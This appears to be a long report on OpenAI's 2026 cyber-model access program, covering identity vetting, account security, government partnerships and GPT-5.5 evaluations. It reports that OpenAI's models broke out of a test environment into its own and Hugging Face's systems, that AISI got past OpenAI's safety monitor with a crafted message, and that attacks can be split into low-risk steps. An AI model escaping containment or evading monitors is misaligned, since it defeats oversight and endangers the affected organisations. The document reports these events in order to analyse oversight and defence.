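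The contract between the tester and the chain, including the list of systems it covers, would settle the matter. OpenAI's rules limit members to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. But its published application process covers the organization and its planned work only in general, and a member apparently doesn't have to submit a contract for each job.

In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting, and whether they had permission. Its later guidance for developers still left much of this to customers. OpenAI warned that being in the program "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". It advised developers to compare each action the model proposed with the agreed list of systems, block anything outside it, and ask a person about unclear cases. This advice is sound, but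 it relies on the firm being honest.

Identity checks are still useful, mainly because they deter people and leave a trail for investigators, as Wybitul expected. They work best against careless or opportunistic people, and worst against a government agency or criminal group that can supply someone with a clean record.

### OpenAI's own list of weaknesses

OpenAI listed several ways its safeguards could fail in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, on the day TAC began. Three bear directly on access:

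- A bad actor might pass the vetting. OpenAI expected the process to be a serious obstacle but put the chance of this at "non-zero".
- The company that verifies identities might make a mistake.
- A banned user might come back under a new identity.

The list also included mosaic decomposition, in which an attacker splits a campaign into low-risk steps. Such an attacker might never need to apply to TAC, so a stricter passport check would not stop them.

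OpenAI's main safeguard against vetting failures was to keep monitoring people after it admitted them, but AISI had got past the same monitor before the February release. AISI's testers took about 10 hours to write a single message that could do this. With up to 200 tries per request, the message worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests that OpenAI had supplied. Someone who needed that many tries on a live account would probably trigger many alerts, and OpenAI would know their name if they had verified their identity. The monitor and the identity check are therefore stronger together than either would be alone.

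### Stronger logins from June 1

Even perfect vetting does little good if a criminal can steal an approved member's password. TAC accounts are attractive targets because a thief would get the owner's permissions and good reputation.

OpenAI therefore announced that individual TAC members who used its most capable and permissive cyber models would have to turn on Advanced Account Security by June 1. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT’s new Advanced Account Security features* describes it as an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists and political dissidents.

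The rule was meant to stop phishing, in which a thief sets up a fake login page to collect passwords. A passkey replaces the password with a secret code stored on the owner's device. The owner never types the code, so a fake page can't collect it. The device uses the code to answer a challenge from the real website, and won't answer a look-alike site at a different address.

Organizations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. This was convenient for large companies, which usually manage employee logins centrally, but it meant OpenAI relied on organizations' own statements about their security.

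OpenAI tightened the rule again over the summer, telling individual members that from September 1 they would need a passkey on a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey in a password manager, which can be copied between devices, would no longer be enough. By November, OpenAI was giving October 1 as the deadline for existing members.

The new rules also restrict account recovery. A member who loses the usual ways of signing in has to use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. A member who loses the recovery key as well may never get the account back, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the setting. This stops a thief from talking a support worker into handing over an account.

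These measures protect well against stolen accounts, but they do nothing to stop a member from misusing their own account or logging in and letting someone else use it.

### Customers OpenAI couldn't see

OpenAI's April warning about zero data retention (ZDR) follows from the fact that it relies on monitoring members. Without stored conversations, it can't review a month of requests and notice that a supposed defender has increasingly focused on one bank's network.

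With third-party platforms, the problem is that OpenAI hasn't checked the people sending the requests. For example, if a security company puts an OpenAI model inside its own product and sells that product to 500 businesses, OpenAI has checked the security company but not the businesses' employees who use the product. If the security company also uses zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI has neither the employees' names nor a history of their requests.

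OpenAI named no specific limits in April, but by June the rules were clearer. TAC approval didn't include zero data retention, which customers had to arrange separately. Members could not resell their access, build it into products or pass it on to clients. They had to keep their workspace for internal security work separate from any that served customers, so that requests from unvetted people wouldn't be mixed with those from approved staff.

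This protected the value of the vetting but disadvantaged small organizations, many of which buy security as a product or service because they can't hire experts. Under the June rules, a security firm could use the model to test a clinic's network with permission, but could not give the clinic a tool that included the model. In September, OpenAI opened another way to get access when it announced more than 35 partner products and services that used its cyber models.

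By November, OpenAI also let customers use its most sensitive model, GPT-6 Cyber, with zero data retention (ZDR) if they set up Private Safety Processing. Everyone who used the model through the API had to connect from an approved internet address.

### Privacy concerns about Persona

Through TAC, OpenAI asks security professionals to give their identity documents to an outside company. Researchers raised questions about that company eleven days after the pilot began.

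On February 16, a researcher who goes by Celeste published findings from 2,456 files of Persona's code that had been publicly accessible on a server meant for government customers. The code covered 269 kinds of checks, including facial recognition against watchlists and searches for bad press about a person. It also indicated that Persona could keep faces, ID numbers and other details for up to three years, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026).

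Persona replied that the server was a test system with no personal data on it, that no customer used all 269 checks, and that customers controlled how long Persona kept their users' data. Its chief executive, Rick Song, said the code already reached every user's device in compressed form (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). The code showed outsiders how much Persona could check if a customer asked, but it did not expose anyone's passport.

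Public records showed that Persona had been running a dedicated service called "openai-watchlistdb" since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity checks. *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026) includes the full text of emails in which Song explained the service. He said it compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists, stored nothing, and used no facial data. He also denied that Persona sent any of OpenAI's data to FinCEN, the US Treasury office that tracks financial crime. Celeste found the explanation plausible but could not verify it from outside.

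Song's assurances about stored data and faces applied to that service. TAC applicants go through a different check, which involves a photo of a document. Celeste noted that OpenAI publicly said it keeps verification data for up to a year, much less than the three years in Persona's code.

Even if everything Persona said is true, identity data could still be stolen. In 2025, hackers broke into another contractor and got the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord. A similar theft from TAC could also give spies or criminals a list of people who find and exploit software flaws. Wybitul had warned that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Discord ended a brief trial of Persona in February 2026, but OpenAI remained a customer.

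### Applicants who got stuck

Some legitimate applicants couldn't pass verification. In *["Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success]*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user described being turned down after Persona accepted their ID.

An OpenAI representative replied in the same thread that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the process allowed no retries or appeals.

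The stronger login rules also caused problems. One person had been a member since mid-April with a work email address, but Advanced Account Security wasn't available for that account. OpenAI's support staff suggested using a personal address. The member opened a new account and passed Persona's check again but was then refused, as they wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. The advice was odd, since an employer's email address is better evidence of security work than a personal one.

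Other users had technical or account problems. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a bug bounty hunter who earns rewards for reporting flaws to companies that invite such reports, described a verification page that kept failing and starting over. Another user in the thread had trouble on Windows and Android but was able to register on an iPhone. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a member reported losing access on July 7 because the account was no longer on a paid plan. OpenAI also refuses applicants under 18 and doesn't offer individual access in every region.

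People who got in easily had little reason to post, so these threads can't show how often the process failed. OpenAI automated decisions to avoid arbitrary choices by its staff, but the threads show that this also left staff unable to correct obvious mistakes. Wybitul had recommended manual approval for legitimate researchers who couldn't get the standard credentials. By November, OpenAI was allowing some people a second attempt, but support staff still couldn't overturn a refusal or say which check had caused it.

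OpenAI said on its November help page that it had corrected a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and apologized. Those members had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI did not describe the problem or say how many accounts it affected. The problem may have let some people in without a proper check, since OpenAI responded by removing access.

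## April 21, 2026: the Washington demonstration and access for governments

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber on April 14, US government agencies could not yet use it to defend their own networks. A week later, OpenAI demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 cyber defense practitioners from across the federal government. Some came from national security agencies, and most oversaw daily cyber work, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Reuters relayed the story but could not verify it, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

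### Water utilities and shared intelligence

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the audience that the company's approach would let more companies, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools. Anthropic, by contrast, had given Claude Mythos Preview to around 40 organizations, at least two of them in the federal government.

A company that picks 40 partners is unlikely to pick a small town's water utility, although a break-in there could affect everyone in the town. Under OpenAI's approach, the utility can apply for access itself, but it still needs staff to run the model. A utility's only IT worker would have to check the model's findings and work out how to repair a pump controller without cutting off the water.

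After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, along with access to its cyber models and technical help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The teams reviewed code and system settings, developed patches and confirmed that the fixes worked while the water systems kept running.

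In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to a larger effort of the same kind. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that operators of critical infrastructure had long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defenses. OpenAI also started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes warnings about attacks to state and local governments and could help those too small to hire their own experts.

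At the April event, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said she hoped government departments would work with OpenAI to decide which uses of the model mattered most and to build channels for sharing threat intelligence across sectors. Through such a channel, a hospital could quickly learn of an intruder's program found on a power company's network and search its own computers for it. Axios, which reported her remarks, did not mention any agreement.

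### Vetting a government agency

Government applicants to Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to an unnamed source whom Axios described as familiar with the matter.

An agency's existence and its role in defending important systems are easy to confirm, but its purposes can be harder to judge than a bank's. Some intelligence agencies both protect their own country's networks and break into other countries', and the same flaw is useful for both. TAC's rules forbid testing a system without its owner's permission, so an agency that used the model to spy on a foreign ministry would violate those rules even if its own country's law allowed the operation. OpenAI would have to notice this through monitoring, and an intelligence agency has strong reasons not to let an outside company store its prompts.

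OpenAI published a set of National Security Principles on July 8, which apply to its current and future work with security and law enforcement agencies. The accompanying statement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), lists three restrictions in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had also been about surveillance and autonomous weapons. None of the three restrictions directly addresses hacking a foreign network.

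OpenAI also wrote that many of the most important questions about AI in national security should be answered "through the democratic process", with companies informing those decisions but not making them alone. This position is reasonable, but OpenAI still decides which agencies get its cyber models.

### Briefings for states, allies and Congress

OpenAI was also working with US state governments to give them access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. In the week of the Washington event, it began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios reported, without citing a source, that the aim was to get them vetted and signed up.

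On April 23, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. An unnamed committee aide, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, said the briefings covered recent developments in the companies' most advanced models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure. The aide said they also touched on a White House memo that accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill and copy American models.

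Distilling a model means training another model on its answers so that it picks up some of the original's skills. This matters for cyber defense because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI can't control who uses a copy in another country, even if it checks the identity of everyone who uses GPT-5.4-Cyber.

OpenAI said it had briefed House and Senate committees several times that week, and the White House once. Anthropic described its briefing as part of its regular contact with congressional staff. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings helped make sure that "Congress is asking the right questions".

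Committee members seemed more alarmed by another briefing the same week, about jailbroken models, which have been manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. Using tools that people could already get without vetting, the presenters showed how such a model could help someone carry out a school shooting or bombing. Representative Andy Ogles called it "rather frightening" that most of what he had seen was easy to get "off the shelf", and said Congress was "light years behind".

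### What agencies wanted, and what could slow them down

Axios reported in April that most companies that already had GPT-5.4-Cyber or Mythos Preview were using them to find flaws in their own internal systems. Government agencies had good reason to want the same help, because many depend on old systems that are hard to secure, and a model could find the most serious flaws faster than their staff could.

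These old systems are also hard to patch. Suppose a state benefits office runs its payments on a program from the 1990s, and the model finds 40 serious flaws in it over a weekend. The staff have to write a fix for each flaw and check that payments still arrive. At two fixes a week, that takes 20 weeks. A faster model would find the flaws sooner, but the fixes would still take 20 weeks unless the model could also help write and test them.

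The office can reduce the danger in the meantime, for instance by cutting the program off from the internet or limiting which computers can reach it. It can also repair the worst flaws first, so even a long list is useful if the model ranks the flaws correctly. The ranking may be unreliable, since Mythos Preview had often overrated how serious flaws were.

Some companies are slow to patch too. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) describes a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 45% of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems. The survey covered companies in Europe, so it is weak evidence of how fast a US agency would patch. But many public bodies rely on outside IT providers, and a slow provider delays patching for the agencies it serves.

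### Which governments got access

OpenAI's action plan of late April promised to extend TAC to governments "at every level". Its announcements over the following months named these foreign governments and international bodies:

| Government or body | Access | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada | TAC partnership | July 8 |
| France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands | TAC partnership | July 8 |
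| Japan, South Korea | TAC partnership | July 8 |
| ENISA | TAC partnership | July 8 |
| Ukraine | Daybreak, for civilian infrastructure | September 23 |
| NATO's communications agency | Cyber models for NATO's core institutions | November 17 |

OpenAI said in July that it had set up the TAC partnerships within the past month, so at least six weeks passed between the Five Eyes briefings and a formal partnership with Australia or Canada. It described its relationship with the UK separately, as a growing partnership on "cyber, testing and evaluation". The UK's AISI had been testing OpenAI's models since before the April release. The July statement did not mention New Zealand.

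By the time most of these governments joined, OpenAI had newer models than GPT-5.4-Cyber. The July statement named the partner countries but not the agencies or the models they would use, and a partnership could range from a few analysts with accounts to wide use across a government. Help Net Security reported that Daybreak's users included defense organizations and law enforcement agencies by September.

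### Ukraine

Ukraine needed help with cyber defense more urgently than most countries. Its national incident response team, CERT-UA, handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecommunications. On September 23, OpenAI announced that it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to give Ukrainian teams tools to find flaws and to develop and test fixes.

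Ukraine's access was free and included GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a BBC report cited in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026). This general-purpose model refuses most requests about advanced attack techniques but should still be able to help review code and write patches. A Ukrainian team that wanted to prove a flaw was real by building a difficult exploit would probably need one of the permissive models. It is unclear from the reports whether Ukraine got those too.

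Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the British defense think tank the Royal United Services Institute, told the BBC that big technology companies had long supported Ukraine, partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get. His comments appear in InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's story. He said OpenAI could learn a lot from people who face Russian attacks every day, and that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos welcomed the deal as help for a strong but overstretched team.

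### NATO's 300 billion tokens

NATO's Communications and Information Agency provides OpenAI's cyber models to NATO's core institutions. OpenAI said in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO had used up to 300 billion "raw input and output tokens" a month. For comparison, AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attack on a company network, so NATO's peak monthly use would be enough for 3,000 such attempts.

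The token total shows that NATO was using the models heavily, but not how much software it examined or how many flaws it found. "Up to" means that the figure describes the busiest month, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say what period it had measured. An AI agent may also read the same text many times. If it works through 50,000 tokens of code in 200 steps and rereads all of it at each step, it uses 10 million input tokens. "Raw" presumably means that OpenAI counted every rereading.

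NATO was still working out whether this was good value. In *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026), Dylan Browne, who heads the communications agency, said that wider use would help it understand the costs, "evaluate competing solutions" and make better purchasing decisions. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) reported on December 2 that the alliance was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

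NATO staff also tried the models at Crossed Swords, an exercise held in Tallinn from November 2 to 6. Participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). The organizers emphasized human oversight. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI helped the participants.

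### Results from European agencies

Several European agencies had reported results by November. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four.

ENISA and CERT-EU, the incident response team for EU institutions, also reviewed 27 software projects using models from several companies, including OpenAI, along with other tools. Zorz reported that the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. That rate is slightly higher than the 90.6% in Anthropic's May figures, though the two reviews covered different software and different people checked the results.

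The review can't show how much OpenAI's models contributed, because the agencies used several models. It also examined source code, not running applications, according to a report cited by Fox and Lion. A real mistake in the code may be harmless if another part of the system stops an attacker from reaching it.

Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik then released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

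## Late April 2026: OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan

OpenAI published its action plan for AI and cyber defense, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, on April 29, 2026, eight days after it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington. Sasha Baker, who had spoken at that event, signed the introduction. OpenAI explains in the plan why it offers cyber-capable models to many defenders, then sets out five "pillars" covering what it would do and what it hoped governments would do.

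### A temporary lead

OpenAI predicted that strong hacking ability wouldn't stay within a few American AI companies for long. It considered worldwide availability of models with this ability almost certain, because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source models improve. It therefore wanted the United States and its allies to use their "temporary capability lead" to repair their systems before attackers caught up.

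OpenAI added that attackers don't need the best models, because mid-range ones already help them write phishing messages, scout targets and develop malware, and many of the systems they attack are old or badly patched. Keeping the best models away from defenders would not stop these attacks.

OpenAI settled on "controlled acceleration", getting strong models to trusted defenders quickly while keeping the ability to monitor use and cut off access. It rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the models to a few chosen organizations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, then three weeks old, was the obvious example of the second approach, though the plan doesn't name Anthropic.

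Anthropic had made much the same prediction and used it as a reason to withhold its model, so the prediction alone doesn't determine how many people should get access. A lot depends on how long the lead lasts, and OpenAI gave no estimate. Slow, careful vetting does little harm if the lead lasts two years, but if it lasts six months, a hospital that waits four months for access has lost most of the benefit. *The Defense Factory*, OpenAI's later guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI agents, shows the lead as a gap between two curves, which are labeled as illustrations, not measurements or forecasts.

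### Two promises with a date

OpenAI gave a schedule for only two of its promises. It said it would widen Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) and add security features to ChatGPT accounts "in the coming days". It set no targets for how many defenders it would reach, how much money it would spend or how many flaws it would help fix. The rest of the plan describes existing practices or general intentions.

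| Pillar | OpenAI's part | What it wanted from government | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access | Extend TAC to governments, industry, small infrastructure operators and allies | Help in reaching small operators through federally supported programs | "In the coming days", but "over time" for allies |
| Coordination | Share information about threats with governments and other AI companies | A real-time coordination hub, faster intelligence sharing, a list of priority sectors | None |
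| Security of the models | Strengthen internal security and bring in outside testers | No request | None |
| Monitoring and control | Tie users' obligations to the risk of the model, and withdraw access after abuse | No request | None |
| Help for ordinary users | Add account security features and offer guidance through ChatGPT | No request | "In the coming days" for the account features |

### Reaching small hospitals and utilities

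OpenAI acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run a cyber model themselves. It planned to reach them through intermediaries such as large security vendors, industry groups and companies that manage security for clients without their own experts. It also hoped to use programs supported by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. A clinic with one IT worker might never apply to TAC, but the company that watches its network could use the model to check the clinic's systems and send it a short list of repairs.

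OpenAI said it would prioritize companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, starting with the financial sector. Small operators therefore had to wait for those companies to get access and offer them something useful.

TAC's June ban on building access into products ruled out one of the main ways an intermediary could help. On August 10, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a larger partner program that would put the models directly into security companies' products and services. More than 35 of these products and services launched on September 3, 18 weeks after the action plan.

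The September announcement also included the training pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The center serves thousands of public bodies, including hospitals and schools, but the pilot began with a group of public-sector and water-system defenders. In the same week, OpenAI held its second meeting for utility companies. Participants came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together serve more than half of the US population, though some may not have been using the models yet.

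OpenAI also gave a figure and a deadline in September, which it hadn't done in April. It wanted defenders to use its $1 billion in subsidized access within six months, by about early March 2027. The target measures only use, so a utility could help meet it by spending all of its credits without repairing anything.

Governments got access sooner than small operators, but it still took longer than "days". OpenAI announced its first TAC partnerships with foreign governments on July 8, ten weeks after the plan, and its work with NATO in November. By December it had largely kept its promises on access, though its published figures don't show how many small hospitals or utilities the models had reached.

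### A hub for sharing warnings

The second pillar depended most on people outside OpenAI. OpenAI wanted governments to share information about attackers faster, help decide which sectors to prioritize, and agree with companies on which threats matter most. It suggested that the US government lead a "real-time coordination hub" where AI companies, cloud providers and others could exchange warnings and respond together.

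A hub could catch misuse that one company would miss. Suppose a criminal group uses one company's model to write messages to a bank's employees, a second company's to study the bank's login software, and a third's to write a program that copies files. Each company sees only one step, which may look harmless. If the companies compared payment details or internet addresses, they might discover that the same group is behind all three accounts.

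OpenAI proposed that AI companies share this kind of information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by the leading ones, or a similar body. In December 2025, OpenAI had already described working with other companies through the Forum.

On August 27, four months after the plan, OpenAI again called for better coordination in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter asked governments to strengthen existing channels for sharing intelligence and to coordinate their responses to attacks. It doesn't mention a hub, and it is unclear whether any government has set one up.

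More than 100 organizations backed the letter, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense*. OpenAI's main competitors thus publicly agreed with it that more defenders need access to AI, but their signatures don't show whether the companies were alerting each other to suspicious accounts. The signatories also predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months. CircleID noted that this was their own assessment, not an independent finding, and some of them sell security products that such attacks would make more necessary.

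### Protecting the models from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, where OpenAI can't monitor it, and can train it further to remove its refusals. In the third pillar, OpenAI said it was tightening access to its systems, separating the sensitive ones from the rest, and checking the hardware and software it buys. It also wanted to guard against dishonest or compromised employees by limiting what each person can access, watching for unusual behavior, and keeping records that investigators can use.

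Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI has good reason to keep the details private, because they would help a thief. But an independent auditor could confirm that the protections exist without publishing the details, and OpenAI said in April that it was working with outside organizations to test its security.

OpenAI's later accounts mostly describe work by its own staff. It put more than 250 people on an urgent internal effort to find and fix flaws using its newest cyber models, and published five weeks of figures for the most serious flaws. It cautioned that a fix marked "complete" had not necessarily been independently verified. On November 2, OpenAI said that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its teams to attack its defenses. This is closer to the outside testing OpenAI had promised, although Cathedral was working as its partner and the tests were still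 in preparation.

OpenAI had also listed distillation among the threats in April. Its *Security* news list includes a September 30 post about disrupting a coordinated campaign to distill its models. The company was evidently looking for distillation, but we can't tell from one disrupted campaign how many others succeeded.

The plan's third pillar was about people who might steal a model. The plan has no measures specifically for a model that escapes from a test. That summer, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into parts of its research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks.

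The US government issued advice on this problem on October 16, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. It came from CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department center called CAISSI, apparently the new name for CAISI. They recommended that AI companies:

- put technical barriers around test environments and watch them with outside monitoring tools
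- look for hidden places where AI agents could leave notes for one another
- avoid relying only on other AI systems to restrain the model under test
- decide in advance when to shut down a model or a test
- let independent auditors assess their controls

This voluntary guidance is the federal government's most detailed on securing these tests, but it doesn't create the hub OpenAI had asked for.

### Monitoring and withdrawing access

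In the fourth pillar, OpenAI said that users of riskier models should accept more obligations. These could include identity checks, signed legal statements, basic security measures, a duty to report abuse, and monitoring. If the danger increased after a release, OpenAI could block more requests, lower usage limits, make users log in again, move them to a lower tier, or remove their access.

OpenAI had been using many of these powers since February. It also described a slower form of monitoring that compares past activity with intelligence about known attackers. For example, a security company's account might start connecting from an address that investigators have linked to a ransomware gang. Even if all the account's requests looked like normal work, OpenAI would have reason to suspect that someone had stolen it.

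OpenAI can withdraw access at will. It did so after the fault in its verification process, though to correct its own mistake rather than to respond to abuse. In the plan, OpenAI did not promise to publish how often it downgrades or removes members, or how many of them turn out to be attackers. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how well the monitoring works.

### Scam checks and safer accounts

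The last pillar was for people who don't work in security. OpenAI said ChatGPT users were sending more than 15 million messages a month to ask whether something was a scam. A retiree who gets a text about an unpaid road toll, for example, can paste it into ChatGPT before paying. OpenAI also reported more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly 60 for each such message a month.

The number of questions shows that people want this help, but OpenAI didn't say how often the answers were right. Someone who is told that a fake message is genuine may be more likely to pay than if they had never asked.

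OpenAI appears to have delivered the account features it promised. Advanced Account Security, which some TAC members had to turn on by June 1, was optional for other ChatGPT users. The plan mentioned households, parents, older people and small businesses, but only in a general promise to keep investing in tools and guidance.

### Reactions to the plan

The plan seems to have attracted little detailed comment. Most of the debate that spring was about the models and who should have access to them. Help Net Security contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's tighter control but didn't take a side.

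In *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, the trade publication TechInformed said that for customers, joining the program would be more like getting closely monitored access to a sensitive system than buying ordinary business software. It also expected intermediaries to take on more of the risk of supervising how people use the models. For instance, a security provider that uses a model for 200 clinics has to make sure its employees test only what each clinic has agreed to.

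*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that discussion of such policies must take place in public, and not only between technology companies and the executive branch. It was addressing US strategy in general, but the point also applies to OpenAI's plan. OpenAI said it had based the plan on conversations with experts in federal and state government and at major companies. Those conversations were private, and OpenAI published only the conclusions.

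### The October blueprint

On October 21, OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals that it said built on the April plan. By then it was calling the temporary lead a "defender's window," which it thought was still open.

OpenAI's requests to governments changed the most. In April it had mainly asked them to cooperate. In October it wanted them to require AI developers, companies that host models or build products with them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also called for more spending on cybersecurity and stronger public institutions. It treated insecure software and underfunded maintenance as problems to fix now, whereas in April it had mentioned old and badly patched systems mostly to explain why attacks succeed.

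*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an earlier OpenAI paper, proposed a national framework based on state safety laws, with CAISI as the main federal body for the safety of advanced models. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

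OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and other misbehavior by its models as evidence that the whole industry needed stronger standards. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, since industry-wide rules would bind its competitors too. The April plan had relied on OpenAI's control over its own customers, so an attacker it banned could move to another company's model.

A legal duty on every company that hosts models would make that harder, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who downloads an open model and runs it on a private computer. OpenAI had based its April plan on the expectation that open models would keep improving.

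## April and May 2026: GPT-5.5 matches the model Anthropic withheld

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on April 23, 2026, nine days after it released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users only. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, was better at hacking than GPT-5.4, the model GPT-5.4-Cyber was based on. On April 30, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 did about as well on AISI's tests as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

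Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Defenders therefore had a much shorter head start than Anthropic had expected, which soon became an argument in the dispute over access. But while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, it blocked many of the model's hacking skills on ordinary accounts.

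### What ordinary customers got

Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got GPT-5.5 first, in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI added it to the API a day later because it wanted different safeguards there. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) described the model as an "incremental but important step" in cybersecurity and rated it High, the same as GPT-5.4 and below Critical.

GPT-5.5's improvement over earlier models varied by test. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 81.8%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.4. The gain was much larger on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long operations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an average success rate of 26%, up from 9%, and each success cost about a third as much as before. Irregular had called the High rating of the two earlier models "conservative", but it thought GPT-5.5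 might remove some of the bottlenecks that define the rating. CAISI's experts probed the model on tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

To find out whether GPT-5.5 was Critical, OpenAI had it search for flaws in browsers and other widely used, well-protected software for several days at a time. The model found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained limited control over the program, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work and at turning a crash into something an attacker could use.

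OpenAI also tightened its checks on ordinary accounts with new classifiers that it warned "some users may find annoying initially". For anyone outside Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), the conversation monitor now also restricted help with large-scale vulnerability searches by AI agents and with exploits that chain several flaws together. OpenAI's outside advisers had warned against restricting too much. They wanted many kinds of vulnerability research to stay open to everyone, as long as users worked on their own, open-source or laboratory systems and the model produced only defensive material, such as crash reports and fixes.

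On difficult requests taken from real use, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's cyber policy 92.8% of the time, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4, which left more violations for the monitor to catch. The two models were about equal on requests that OpenAI made up.

The release gave vetted defenders an awkward choice between GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused less, and GPT-5.5, which was more skilled. OpenAI offered verified users GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, starting in Codex, while still inviting operators of critical infrastructure to apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI took two weeks to offer a permissive version of GPT-5.5.

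### AISI's expert-level tasks

AISI tests models on 95 separate hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI built the advanced tasks with the security companies Irregular and Crystal Peak Security, and they include reverse engineering, exploiting memory flaws, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. The table gives the results for the highest level and for "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company.

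| Model | Expert-level tasks | Simulated attack, April | Simulated attack, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | Not reported |

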